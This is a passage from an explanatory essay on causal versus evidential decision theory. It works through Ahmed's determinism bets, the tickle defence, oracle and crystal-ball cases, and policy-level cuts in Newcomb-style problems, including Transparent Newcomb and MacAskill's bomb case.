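An imagined history that departs early from the actual one need not differ from it noticeably. On Cian Dorr's account, which McNamara summarises, the worlds most similar to ours obey our laws perfectly and share our large-scale history, but differ in microscopic detail. For someone choosing whether to chew gum, it hardly matters whether they imagine a miracle in their brain a second ago or slightly different particle positions in the distant past.

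The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which it matters how late the imagined history departs from the actual one. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on P. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain of determinism, but she doesn't know which bet she will take.

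| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The remote past affects Suzie's payoff by two routes, one of which bypasses her choice:

Remote past → Choice → Payoff

Remote past → Truth of P → Payoff

Let p be her probability that P is true. A late cut, or a miracle just before she moves her hand, leaves p the same for both options:

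U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out ahead by $9 whatever p is. Yet Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Cutting at the remote past gives these results. Setting the past to any state that leads to Bet 1 makes P false, while any state that leads to Bet 2 makes it true:

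U(Bet 1) = −$1

U(Bet 2) = +$1

EDT gives the same figures. The usual worry that many different histories could have led to the same act has no force here, since every history that leads to a given bet produces the same winnings. (Those histories might differ in other things that Suzie cares about, but the example ignores them.)

Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. A bookmaker who offered the bets repeatedly would be certain to win a dollar each time someone chose Bet 1. Ahmed also argues that, in every world a causal theorist considers, taking Bet 1 amounts to betting at 10 to 1 that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes.

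Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, which causal decision theorists already know, has the same structure. In both cases, one option is better whatever the past was like, but the agent is sure to do worse by taking it. Ahmed argues that the cases differ because many thoughtful people still take two boxes against a perfect predictor, but he found nobody who would take Bet 1. He adds that perfect predictors are far-fetched, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

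Some of the problem remains even without determinism. Ahmed describes a version with chancy laws, in which Bet 1 pays $3 or loses $1 and Bet 2 pays $1 or loses $3. Both bets win if the world was in a certain state in the distant past. Given the laws, that state is 20% likely if the agent takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if the agent takes Bet 2. Bet 1 is then worth 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20 on average, and Bet 2 is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = +$0.20. CDT still recommends Bet 1, because it pays $2 more than Bet 2 whatever the past state was. This version is less persuasive than the original because Bet 1 can now win without breaking any law, so a committed two-boxer can take it for the same reasons they take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

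### Departing earlier does not solve it

Those who reject miracles can answer Ahmed that if Suzie had moved her hand differently, the remote past would have been different too, and so would the truth value of P. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz notes that combining Dorr's account with Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the recommendations that Ahmed wants. Ahmed replies that a theory using backtracking counterfactuals would not deserve to be called "causal". The dispute is partly about a label, but it also matters whether Suzie should think that how she moves her hand makes a difference to what happened in 10 million BC.

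A better objection is that one can construct a similar bet against Dorr's account. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, keeps Ahmed's payoffs but changes the proposition. The new proposition is that the laws lead from the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday to the agent's taking Bet 2. On Dorr's account the laws stay the same whichever bet the agent takes, so the proposition's truth doesn't depend on the choice, and Bet 1 again comes out $9 ahead.

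Imagining a late departure leads to bad choices in bets about what the past was like, and imagining an early departure that obeys the laws leads to bad choices in bets about what the laws imply given the actual past. In both cases, the calculation gives weight to an outcome the agent is certain will not happen.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

Some causal theorists accept Bet 1. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that a large family of decision theories cannot handle such cases satisfactorily. He thinks causal theorists are under pressure to accept Bet 1, because the argument for it is the same as the argument for taking two boxes. Most of the replies are attempts to avoid accepting Bet 1.

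Joyce (2016) denies that Suzie faces a real decision, though he does not claim that determinism rules out choice in general. Somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider the possibilities "rain" and "no rain", both of which leave the choice open. But Suzie's winnings depend on possibilities that each allow only one act. According to Joyce, an agent who deliberates in those terms is "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

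Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, ask why caring about a proposition should affect whether one has a decision to make. A believer in determinism thinks that something settled the umbrella choice too, and still deliberates about it. They also describe a case in which each possible state rules out only one of three options:

| | State 1, rules out A | State 2, rules out B | State 3, rules out C |
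|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two options open, so Joyce cannot easily dismiss this as a non-decision. If the agent thinks state 1 is likely enough, standard CDT recommends A because A would yield 100 in that state. But state 1 rules A out, so nobody can collect the 100, and anyone who takes A gets nothing.

Sandgren and Williamson propose removing such outcomes before calculating. The agent crosses out any combination of act and state that would certainly break the laws, rescales the probabilities of the states that remain for each act, and then applies CDT as usual. In the table, A is now worth 0, and B and C are worth 10 each. For Suzie, the only remaining outcomes are losing $1 on Bet 1 and gaining $1 on Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction would not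 break the laws, so the agent crosses nothing out and takes both boxes.

This repair is modest and has a clear rationale, since it is pointless to act for the sake of something one knows cannot happen. But the repair depends heavily on certainty. If Suzie is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice, a strict version of the rule crosses nothing out, and Bet 1 again comes out best. Sandgren and Williamson consider crossing out outcomes that are only very likely to break the laws, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and they do not commit to doing so.

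Kment's counterexample adds a coin toss from yesterday that had a 40% chance of heads. Raising one's hand now wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising the hand makes it certain that P is false, so it wins only with heads, a 40% chance. Lowering it likewise has a 60% chance of winning. But winning and losing are each lawfully possible with either act, so on Kment's reading the rule removes nothing and recommends raising the hand.

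The rule also fails in a companion case, in which an agent who is confident that a deterministic law L is true must assert or deny it. Suppose L is true and the agent asserts it. On Lewis's theory, if they had denied it instead, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and the denial correct. Denying L therefore never looks worse than asserting it, however confident the agent is that L is true.

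A causal graph avoids this result. The act has no influence on L, so a cut at the act leaves L as probable as before and favours asserting it. But the graph then combines a true deterministic law, an unchanged past and a different act, which is impossible. Williamson and Sandgren openly accept something like this in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, where one of their two solutions adds impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals. Cutting at the act also still leaves the probability of P unchanged, so it gives Suzie the same bad advice as before.

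Kment revises CDT more thoroughly. He thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. For Suzie, raising her hand is compatible with them only if P is false, and lowering it only if P is true, so she should take Bet 2.

The result is a mixture of the two main theories. Let D be the hypothesis that the unaffected facts determine what the agent does, and let w be the probability of D on the assumption that option a is compatible with those facts. Then:

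U(a) = w × (EDT's value for a, given D) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for a, given not-D)

This looks like the averaging rule that Stern rejected, except that its weights depend on whether the past settles the choice rather than on whether the agent is intervening.

On this theory, an agent who faces Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor and is certain of D should follow EDT, which favours taking one box by $979,000. An agent who is certain that D is false should follow CDT, which favours taking both boxes by $1,000, even if the past gives one of the choices a 99.99% chance. Kment replies that this jump from one recommendation to the other is unsurprising, because under determinism the assumption that one can take one box already implies that one will.

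That explains the jump, but two-boxers will still find the theory hard to accept. Suppose the agent has some doubt about D and thinks that, if D is true, the two choices are equally likely. With the figures above, the formula favours one box once the probability of D exceeds about 0.2%. Few people could be confident enough that determinism is false to stay below that threshold, so under a theory meant to keep what was right in CDT, nearly everyone should take one box at these stakes.

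McNamara's more recent reply keeps the formula of CDT but changes the account of similarity. In his view, the context makes certain questions salient, and these must have the same answers in the most similar world as in the actual one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent keeps the contents of the box fixed and so takes both boxes. Suzie's case raises two questions, whether P is true and whether the laws hold, and the recommendation depends on which answer is kept fixed. McNamara handles the conflict by keeping fixed only what the two questions have in common. In Suzie's case they have nothing in common, so the calculation gives the same recommendation as EDT, and she takes Bet 2.

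This matches the common verdicts on both problems, and people's shifting judgements about Fred and the net make it plausible that context matters. But an agent now has to know which questions are salient before deciding which facts to hold fixed. A one-boxer could say that the predictor's reliability is as salient in Newcomb's problem as the laws are in Suzie's. McNamara would then need a reason for treating them differently that does not assume the causal answer.

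## Combining a cut with what the agent already knows

A cut determines which facts stay fixed while the agent compares options, but the agent needs evidence to judge how probable those facts are. For example, someone whose genetic test shows that they carry the CGTA gene should stop giving it a probability of one half.

The agent therefore has to both update on the evidence and make the cut. Evidence about things upstream of the choice causes little trouble, provided that the cut does not erase it. If the evidence is about things downstream, such as a glimpse of tomorrow in a crystal ball, the recommendation can depend on whether the agent updates or cuts first.

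### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler feels inclined to play. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust the odds accordingly. The four combinations are equally likely, and the last two columns show the chance of winning on each machine.

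| | Inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights on | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights on | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The hidden factors reach the payout by two routes:

Drink and lights → Inclination → Choice → Payout

Drink and lights → Payout

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time. Those who toss a coin to choose a machine win 30% of the time, because each machine's column averages 30%. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, and the state's inspectors test this by paying gamblers to play a machine picked at random. The casino passes the test, although its ordinary customers win at half the required rate.

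A gambler who notices their inclination before acting on it can do better than one who flips a coin. Someone inclined towards machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on. In those two rows, machine 1 wins (10 + 20) / 2 = 15% of the time and machine 2 wins (50 + 40) / 2 = 45%. The figures are reversed for someone inclined towards machine 2. A gambler who always plays against their inclination therefore wins 45% of the time.

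This third rule cuts the graph at the choice and keeps the inclination as evidence. With i for the inclination the gambler has noticed, it picks the machine a with the highest value of:

E[Payout | do(Choice = a), Inclination = i]

The cut has to come after the inclination has formed. Cutting at the inclination itself, as if a hypnotist had implanted it, removes the arrow from drink and lights to the inclination, so the inclination no longer indicates which row of the table the gambler is in. All four rows are equally likely again, and both machines pay 30%. A graph that combines the inclination and the choice in one variable has the same defect, because a cut there also discards the information the inclination provides.

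The reason for cutting late in the casino is different from the reason in the gum problem. In the gum problem, an upstream cut treated what the gene does by another route as an effect of the act, whereas in the casino it discards information the gambler could have used.

The gambler doesn't need to see the casino's table to find the better rule. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards machine 2, and they win 15% of the time when they play it. The inspectors' trial shows that machine 2 pays 30% to gamblers in general. If x is its payout to those inclined towards machine 1, then:

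0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x

so x = 0.45. Neither the trial nor the record of ordinary play reveals this on its own, since each makes the two machines look equally good. With more than two machines this algebra is not enough, but one can ask gamblers to state their inclinations and then randomise separately within each group.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays each. A standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations finished about 150 wins behind the best possible strategy, as expected when its chance of winning each play was 15 percentage points lower. A version that recorded the inclination finished 11 wins behind, and one that also used the data from ordinary play finished about 1 behind, so most of the improvement came from recording the inclination.

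The method requires the inclination to form in the usual way, but gamblers who expect to switch machines may no longer feel the same initial pull. By Kavka's reasoning, they also cannot strictly intend to play a machine they plan to abandon, so "inclination" is a better word than "intention". Stern's rule for uncertain interventions addresses a different situation, in which the agent evaluates intentions as options, whereas the gambler has already noticed the inclination and is evaluating a later choice.

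### The tickle defence

EDT also recommends switching machines once the gambler has noticed the inclination. In the graph, drink and lights influence the choice only through the inclination, so once the gambler knows the inclination, the choice provides no further evidence about drink or lights. Conditioning on the choice then gives the same 15% and 45% as cutting the graph at the choice.

The tickle defence applies this reasoning to the gum problem, with a craving in place of the inclination:

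Gene → Craving → Choice → Death

Gene → Death

Suppose that 95% of people with the craving carry the gene, and that an agent has noticed the craving. If the gene influences chewing only through the craving, the agent's probability of carrying it is 0.95 whether they chew or abstain:

P(death | craving, chew) = 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 85.0%

P(death | craving, abstain) = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 94.6%

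EDT now favours chewing by the same margin as a cut at the act.

Not every influence on a choice produces a feeling that the agent can notice. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore proposed a more general version, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out and defends. It replaces the craving with the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, sometimes called a "metatickle":

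1. A common cause leads a rational agent to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
2. The agent believes this, and knows what their beliefs and desires are.
3. Given that knowledge, the act is no further evidence about the common cause.
4. Therefore EDT and CDT recommend the same act.

The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor must have detected something that influences the agent's choice. If that influence works through beliefs and desires the agent already knows about, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the opaque box is empty. Yudkowsky notes that the defence's proponents believe it leads to two-boxing, which makes it awkward for anyone who was attracted to EDT because EDT takes one box.

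The second premise requires much more self-knowledge in Newcomb's problem than in the gum problem. With the usual stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box is over 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The gap was originally 98 points, so introspection has to remove nearly all of it before EDT recommends two-boxing.

The gum problem requires less self-knowledge. Suppose an agent who has examined their desires would be 50% likely to carry the gene if they abstained. EDT would recommend abstaining only if they would be more than 58% likely to carry it if they chewed. An agent with only fairly good self-knowledge could therefore follow EDT and still chew the gum.

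Lewis objected that agents who know themselves less well need advice too. Their choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best version of each theory, used by someone capable of using it. This is reasonable for finding out whether the theories differ in principle, but it does not help the person with an unnoticed craving, for whom conditioning on the act still makes protective gum look deadly.

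Skyrms raised a further problem by modelling deliberation step by step. An agent facing the boxes leans further towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. As the agent grows surer of what they will do, the act gradually stops being evidence about the box. An agent who starts out undecided still sees a strong correlation, so they lean towards one box. The correlation then weakens until exactly that gap of 0.1 points remains and the two options have equal value. Deliberation stops there, when the agent is nearly certain to take one box and has not reached the causal answer.

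Huttegger answers that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating while the act still carries information. In his alternative model, the agent keeps examining their own attitudes, which weakens the remaining correlation further, and ends up taking both boxes. But the model assumes that reflection keeps weakening the correlation, which a critic of the tickle defence would doubt. Huttegger accepts that this might not happen if the agent believes the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide.

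A predictor with a 99% success rate may well be in that position. If its record is just as good among people who have carefully examined their own motives, their choice is still evidence about the prediction, and EDT still favours one box. Cutting the graph at the choice favours two boxes whether or not the agent knows their own motives.

### Why the order matters for some evidence

Cravings and inclinations are upstream of the choice, so one can update on them before or after the cut and get the same answer. As before, let e be a full list of background circumstances and Uₐ(e) the utility in those circumstances when an intervention sets the act to a. Let N be the news the agent has received, and Nₐ the proposition that N would be true under that intervention. The two orders are:

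Update, then cut: Σₑ P(e | N) Uₐ(e)

Cut, then update: Σₑ P(e | Nₐ) Uₐ(e)

If the act has no influence on whether N is true, then N and Nₐ are true in exactly the same circumstances, and the formulas agree. They can disagree only when the news concerns an effect of the choice. (Both formulas use the news. Some theorists argue that an agent should sometimes set an observation aside and choose a policy as if they had not yet made it.)

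News about the future may concern something the choice does not affect. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. Before you decide, a reliable oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. Betting does not influence the coin, so the bet is worth −$50 under both orders. Imagining a fresh toss after the cut would wrongly make the bet worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, whatever the oracle had told you.

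### A door in a crystal ball

Stern discusses an example by Nevin Climenhaga in which the order does matter. Tonight a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down the door if necessary, and steal everything he can. An infallible crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot but not affect which house the burglar picks.

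Burglary → Door down ← Kick

Suppose the pain is as bad as losing $10 and a burglary is as bad as losing $10,000. Suppose that before you looked into the ball, there was a 1% chance that you would kick the door down tonight.

If you update first, the probability of a burglary becomes 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9.1%. The cut then holds this fixed, because the burglary is not downstream of the kick:

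U(kick) = −$10 − 0.091 × $10,000 = −$920

U(do not kick) = −0.091 × $10,000 = −$910

If you cut first, you ask what the news would indicate given each act. If you kick the door, it will be down whether or not the burglar comes, so the probability of a burglary stays at 0.1%. If you do not kick it, only the burglar could have broken it:

U(kick) = −$10 − 0.001 × $10,000 = −$20

U(do not kick) = −1 × $10,000 = −$10,000

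Updating first favours leaving the door alone by $10, however likely you were to kick it. Cutting first favours kicking by $9,980.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends causal graphs to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers, and cuts the graph before taking account of what the agent knows. Stern explains why. You intervene when you choose, so you should interpret the news on the assumption that you are intervening. If you interpret it as though you won't choose, you ignore one possible explanation for the broken door.

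This is a sensible way to predict what will happen after each act, but a strange way to choose between acts if you want to credit an act only with its effects. Kicking the door only provides a harmless explanation for what the ball showed, and does nothing to keep the burglar away.

Stern mentions a real correlation that makes the difficulty more serious. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often, because other causes of low birth weight tend to be more dangerous. If an oracle told a pregnant woman that her baby would be small, cutting first could lead her to count the baby's survival as a reason to take up smoking.

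### A second cut at what the agent foresees

Hitchcock's order looks better in another of Stern's examples. You would enjoy smoking, which causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should clearly smoke, since your lungs will blacken anyway. Cutting first gives the same answer, because once you know the state of your lungs, smoking is no further evidence about cancer.

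To keep this verdict without having to kick the door, Stern proposes a second cut, at the variable the oracle or crystal ball revealed. You calculate as if something independent of both you and the burglar had broken the door. The burglary then keeps its original probability of 0.1% under either act, so kicking is worth −$20 and not kicking −$10. In the smoking example, you calculate as if your lungs will blacken for reasons unrelated to your choice.

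| | Broken door | Black lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Update, then cut at the act | Leave it alone | Do not smoke |
| Cut at the act, then update | Kick it | Smoke |
| Cut at the act and at the foreseen fact | Leave it alone | Smoke |

(The top right entry assumes, with Gallow, that you are confident nothing except smoking blackens lungs.)

Stern admits that you have no reason to believe what the second cut supposes. For all you know, the door will be down because you are going to kick it. He defends the supposition with a view of choice like Ramsey's, on which a choice is genuine only if it is independent of everything the agent already has evidence about. Cutting at the act is enough to make the choice independent of ordinary evidence, but making it independent of foreseen effects requires the second cut.

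The second cut is also useful in ordinary cases that involve no crystal ball. Suppose a medical model contains a variable for whether a patient's lungs will blacken, and a scan today shows that they are already black. The user can enter this result only at that variable, which the graph places downstream of the decision to smoke. But today's decision cannot have caused blackening that was already there. Cutting at the lung variable represents the evidence correctly.

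### Knowing an outcome and being unable to change it

Gallow defends updating first in all these cases. In the smoking example, he accuses Stern of confusing what you know with what you can control. If you smoke, you know that your lungs will blacken, but not that they would have blackened even if you hadn't smoked. When smoking is the only likely cause, someone who hears the prophecy, smokes and dies of cancer has died because they smoked.

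Gallow recommends imagining that a friend is in your position and you have better information. In one of his examples, Santa has put a toy in one child's gift and coal in another's. An oracle announces that the toy is in whichever gift one of the children, a girl, is about to mark with a sticker. If she cuts first, she will conclude that she should mark her own gift. If doing so costs $90 and the toy is worth $100 to her, an onlooker who can see inside both gifts would think she was wasting her money, whichever one held the toy. Gallow thinks marking her own gift is like one-boxing, since both bring good news about something already settled.

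This comparison will not persuade a one-boxer, because the same onlooker would advise taking both boxes. It is more useful to someone who already accepts a cut at the act in Newcomb's problem and would need a reason to treat an oracle's report differently from a predictor's guess.

Updating first can lead CDT to advise against whichever act you expect to choose. Suppose a rare gene can also blacken the lungs. If you expect to smoke, smoking is the likely explanation for the prophecy, so abstaining would probably save your lungs. If you are nearly sure that you will abstain, the gene is the likely explanation, so smoking would do no further harm. Gallow regards this as a real problem, but an old one. Gibbard and Harper described a traveller choosing between Aleppo and Damascus who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the traveller would pick. CDT's advice shifts in the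 same way there, even though the case involves no oracle.

His objection to Stern's rule is harder to answer. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. A second cut fixes that gain whichever sum you take, so both options are worth the same and you may as well take the $1. Updating first leads you to expect that you will take the $100, but it still values the $1 at $1. Cutting first leaves the value of taking the $1 undefined, because the oracle's news would then be impossible. The second cut therefore works for the patient whose lungs are already black, but it fails when the agent's own choice will cause the foreseen fact.

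These examples also show a gap in Meek and Glymour's claim that the two theories differ only over whether choices are interventions. Suppose you are certain that your decision about the door is an intervention. If you condition on that intervention and on what the ball showed, as EDT requires, you should kick the door. On the causal calculation, you should still leave it alone. You and a defender of EDT could therefore agree about every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether to kick.

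## Cutting at the agent's disposition or policy

Genes and the remote past are bad places to cut the causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition looks more promising because the predictor studied it.

### Newcomb's problem with the cut at the disposition

The disposition reaches the payoff by two routes:

Disposition → Choice → Payoff

Disposition → Prediction → Contents of the box → Payoff

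Setting the disposition therefore changes both the choice and the prediction. If the agent always acts on its disposition and the predictor reads either disposition correctly 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for a one-boxing disposition and $11,000 for a two-boxing one. At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

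Almost none of this comes from the act of taking one box. Giving a two-boxer the prediction that a one-boxer usually gets would raise the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth an expected $980,000. Switching from two boxes to one, with the prediction held fixed, costs $1,000. The disposition determines the choice, but it also affects the payoff through the prediction, independently of the choice, so the irrelevance result does not apply.

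The disposition cut differs from EDT on the gum problem, where the gene is upstream of the disposition:

Gene → Disposition → Chewing → Death

Gene → Death

Setting the disposition leaves the probability of carrying the gene at one half, and the death rates are 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, the same as with a cut at the act. An agent who always cuts at the disposition will chew the gum and take one box. Cutting there gives one-boxers the stopping place that the regress argument requires, without going back to a gene or a childhood.

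The recommendation depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it checks for a gene that 99% of one-boxers have and 99% of two-boxers lack, instead of studying anyone's reasoning. Cutting at the disposition then leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. EDT still favours taking one box, because it responds to the correlation regardless of its cause.

A designer could build a machine that uses either cut. One kind of machine treats its action as the variable to set, so it has to assume that its action is uncorrelated with the prediction, however good the predictor's record. The other kind treats its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, as the variable to set. If the predictor has scanned that circuitry, the second machine will calculate that circuitry that makes it take one box would also have led the predictor to fill the box.

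### Spohn's case for one-boxing within CDT

Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 onwards, but came to think that two-boxers sound self-pitying when they complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. In the 2012 paper that also discusses the toxin puzzle, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, and that to reach this conclusion they only need to include the decision situation in the causal graph. The decision situation consists of the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the choice.

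Eells had already drawn such a graph. The choice and the prediction do not cause each other, so Eells supposed that some further factor, X, causes both:

X → Decision situation → Choice

X → Prediction

The tickle defence applies to this graph, so agents who know their own decision situation take both boxes. Spohn changes one thing, which is to make the decision situation itself the common cause:

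Decision situation → Choice

Decision situation → Prediction

A decision that causes one-boxing now also causes the box to be full, through ordinary causal arrows. Spohn admits that the argument depends on the possibility that decisions have effects apart from the acts they lead to. This possibility is familiar from everyday life, though, since people's intentions show in their faces and gestures, and we find it eerie when someone's never show.

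The usual graph of Newcomb's problem leaves out the decision situation, which is the common cause of the choice and the prediction. The two are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws it from the choice to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. The arrow represents the missing common cause, not backwards causation. Surgery at the choice deletes only the arrows into the choice, so this arrow remains, and CDT's formula then favours taking one box.

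The argument depends mostly on the direction of that arrow. Spohn defends it by considering a decision with some side effects that come before the act and others that come after it. If the arrows followed the order of time, surgery would delete the link to the earlier side effects and keep the link to the later ones, although both have the same causal relation to the decision. That is a good reason to treat the two alike, but dropping both links would also do this. Keeping both is right if the agent is setting the decision situation, and dropping both is right if the agent is setting only the act. We therefore can't use the rule for arrows to determine which of these the agent is setting.

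Spohn's argument also requires the agent to set some knowledge aside. In Spohn's full model, as in Eells's, agents are certain which decision situation they are in. If they used this knowledge to compare the options, their choice would give them no evidence about the prediction, and they would take both boxes. Spohn excludes this knowledge from the comparison because agents' beliefs about what they will choose play no part in making the choice. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also recommends taking one box, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

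### Policies as variables

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli replace the rather vague notion of a disposition with the more exact one of a mechanism. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value determines how the variable depends on its other parents. For example, the sprinkler's mechanism would be the rule that makes it run on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of wet-season days.

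The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. If there is only one decision to make, this is the same as the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy influences the rule by which the predictor makes predictions:

Policy → Choice → Payoff

Policy → Prediction rule → Prediction → Payoff

There are now two quantities an agent could maximise. CDT sets the act and uses whatever the agent has observed:

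E[U | do(Act = a), Observation]

The alternative sets the policy and leaves the observation out:

E[U | do(Policy = π)]

MacDermott and colleagues call this second rule updateless CDT. They treat FDT as the same rule with a logical reading of "policy", which matters when a copy of the agent is also choosing, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each quantity corresponds to a randomised trial. To estimate the effect of an act, one would randomly tell people facing the boxes to take one or both, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. People told to take both would leave with $1,000 more on average than people told to take one. To estimate the effect of a policy, one would randomly assign people a policy before the predictor examined them. People given the one-boxing policy would leave with $979,000 more on average than people given the two-boxing policy. Both results would be correct,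 so more data from either trial would not settle which result an agent facing the boxes should act on.

### When the agent can see the money

A policy is upstream of what the agent sees, because it specifies what the agent would do for each possible observation, not just the one it actually makes. This makes little difference in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing that bears on what is in the opaque box. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

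The wording of that condition matters. Suppose the predictor instead predicted only whether the agent will take one box, and the agent's policy was to take one box if and only if the million is missing. Predicting one-boxing would fill the box and make the agent take both, while predicting two-boxing would leave it empty and make the agent take one. No predictor could be accurate about such an agent, and the graph would contain a loop from prediction to choice and back. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting predictions depend on the agent's policy instead of on the act.

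With a 99% predictor, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box always | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes always | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

A cut at the policy selects the top row, so an agent who sees the million should leave the other $1,000 behind. A cut at the act compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both. EDT also takes both, because once the money is in view the act has nothing left to reveal about it. (One sentence in the paper has CDT taking one box here, but this is a slip, as the paper's own table of results shows.)

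To get the one-boxing answer, the agent has to move the cut and also disregard the observation. The next table compares the top policy with "both boxes always", or the corresponding acts, for an agent who has seen a full box:

| | Uses the observation | Ignores the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the act | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Cut at the policy | Both boxes, by $1,000 | One box, by $979,010 |

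An agent who sets the policy but still uses the observation already knows that the million is there, so a policy of leaving $1,000 behind can only lose money. MacDermott and colleagues remark more generally that, for an agent who keeps using observations, it is hard to find a reasonable problem in which moving the cut changes the answer. But in the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent has no relevant observation to ignore, moving the cut is enough to change the recommendation from two boxes to one.

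The advice can be stranger if the predictor bases its decision on a different prediction. Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* discusses an agent who sees that the large box is empty. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box alone on seeing the large one empty. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty and take everything when it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990. One in a hundred agents with this policy will see an empty box, leave the $1,000 and get nothing. A commenter on Demski's essay objects that anyone who sees an empty box should obviously take the $1,000. That is correct for the predictor in MacDermott and colleagues' version, but the policy calculation gives the opposite answer for this one.

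### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case with a much larger possible loss than $1,000. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left costs nothing, but you can see a bomb in it, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there if and only if a simulation of you took Right, and left a note saying that the simulation did take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are alone in the universe and will never meet another agent, so you have no reputation to protect.

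Stipulate that burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, and that the simulation showed you a bomb in Left. A cut at the act, with the bomb in view, gives:

Cost of Left = $1,000,000,000

Cost of Right = $100

A cut at the policy asks instead how people who would take Left on seeing a bomb do in general. Nearly all of them find no bomb:

Cost of the Left policy = 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000,000 = $0.000000000000001

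Cost of the Right policy = (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100 ≈ $100

The policy cut therefore recommends Left, and would do so unless burning to death were worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill uses the example against FDT, but updateless CDT also recommends Left, because the problem comes from ignoring the observation. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

MacAskill argues that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you know the state of the world and what each act would yield in it, you should choose the act that yields the most. The principle is hard to deny in the bomb case.

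### Doing better on average

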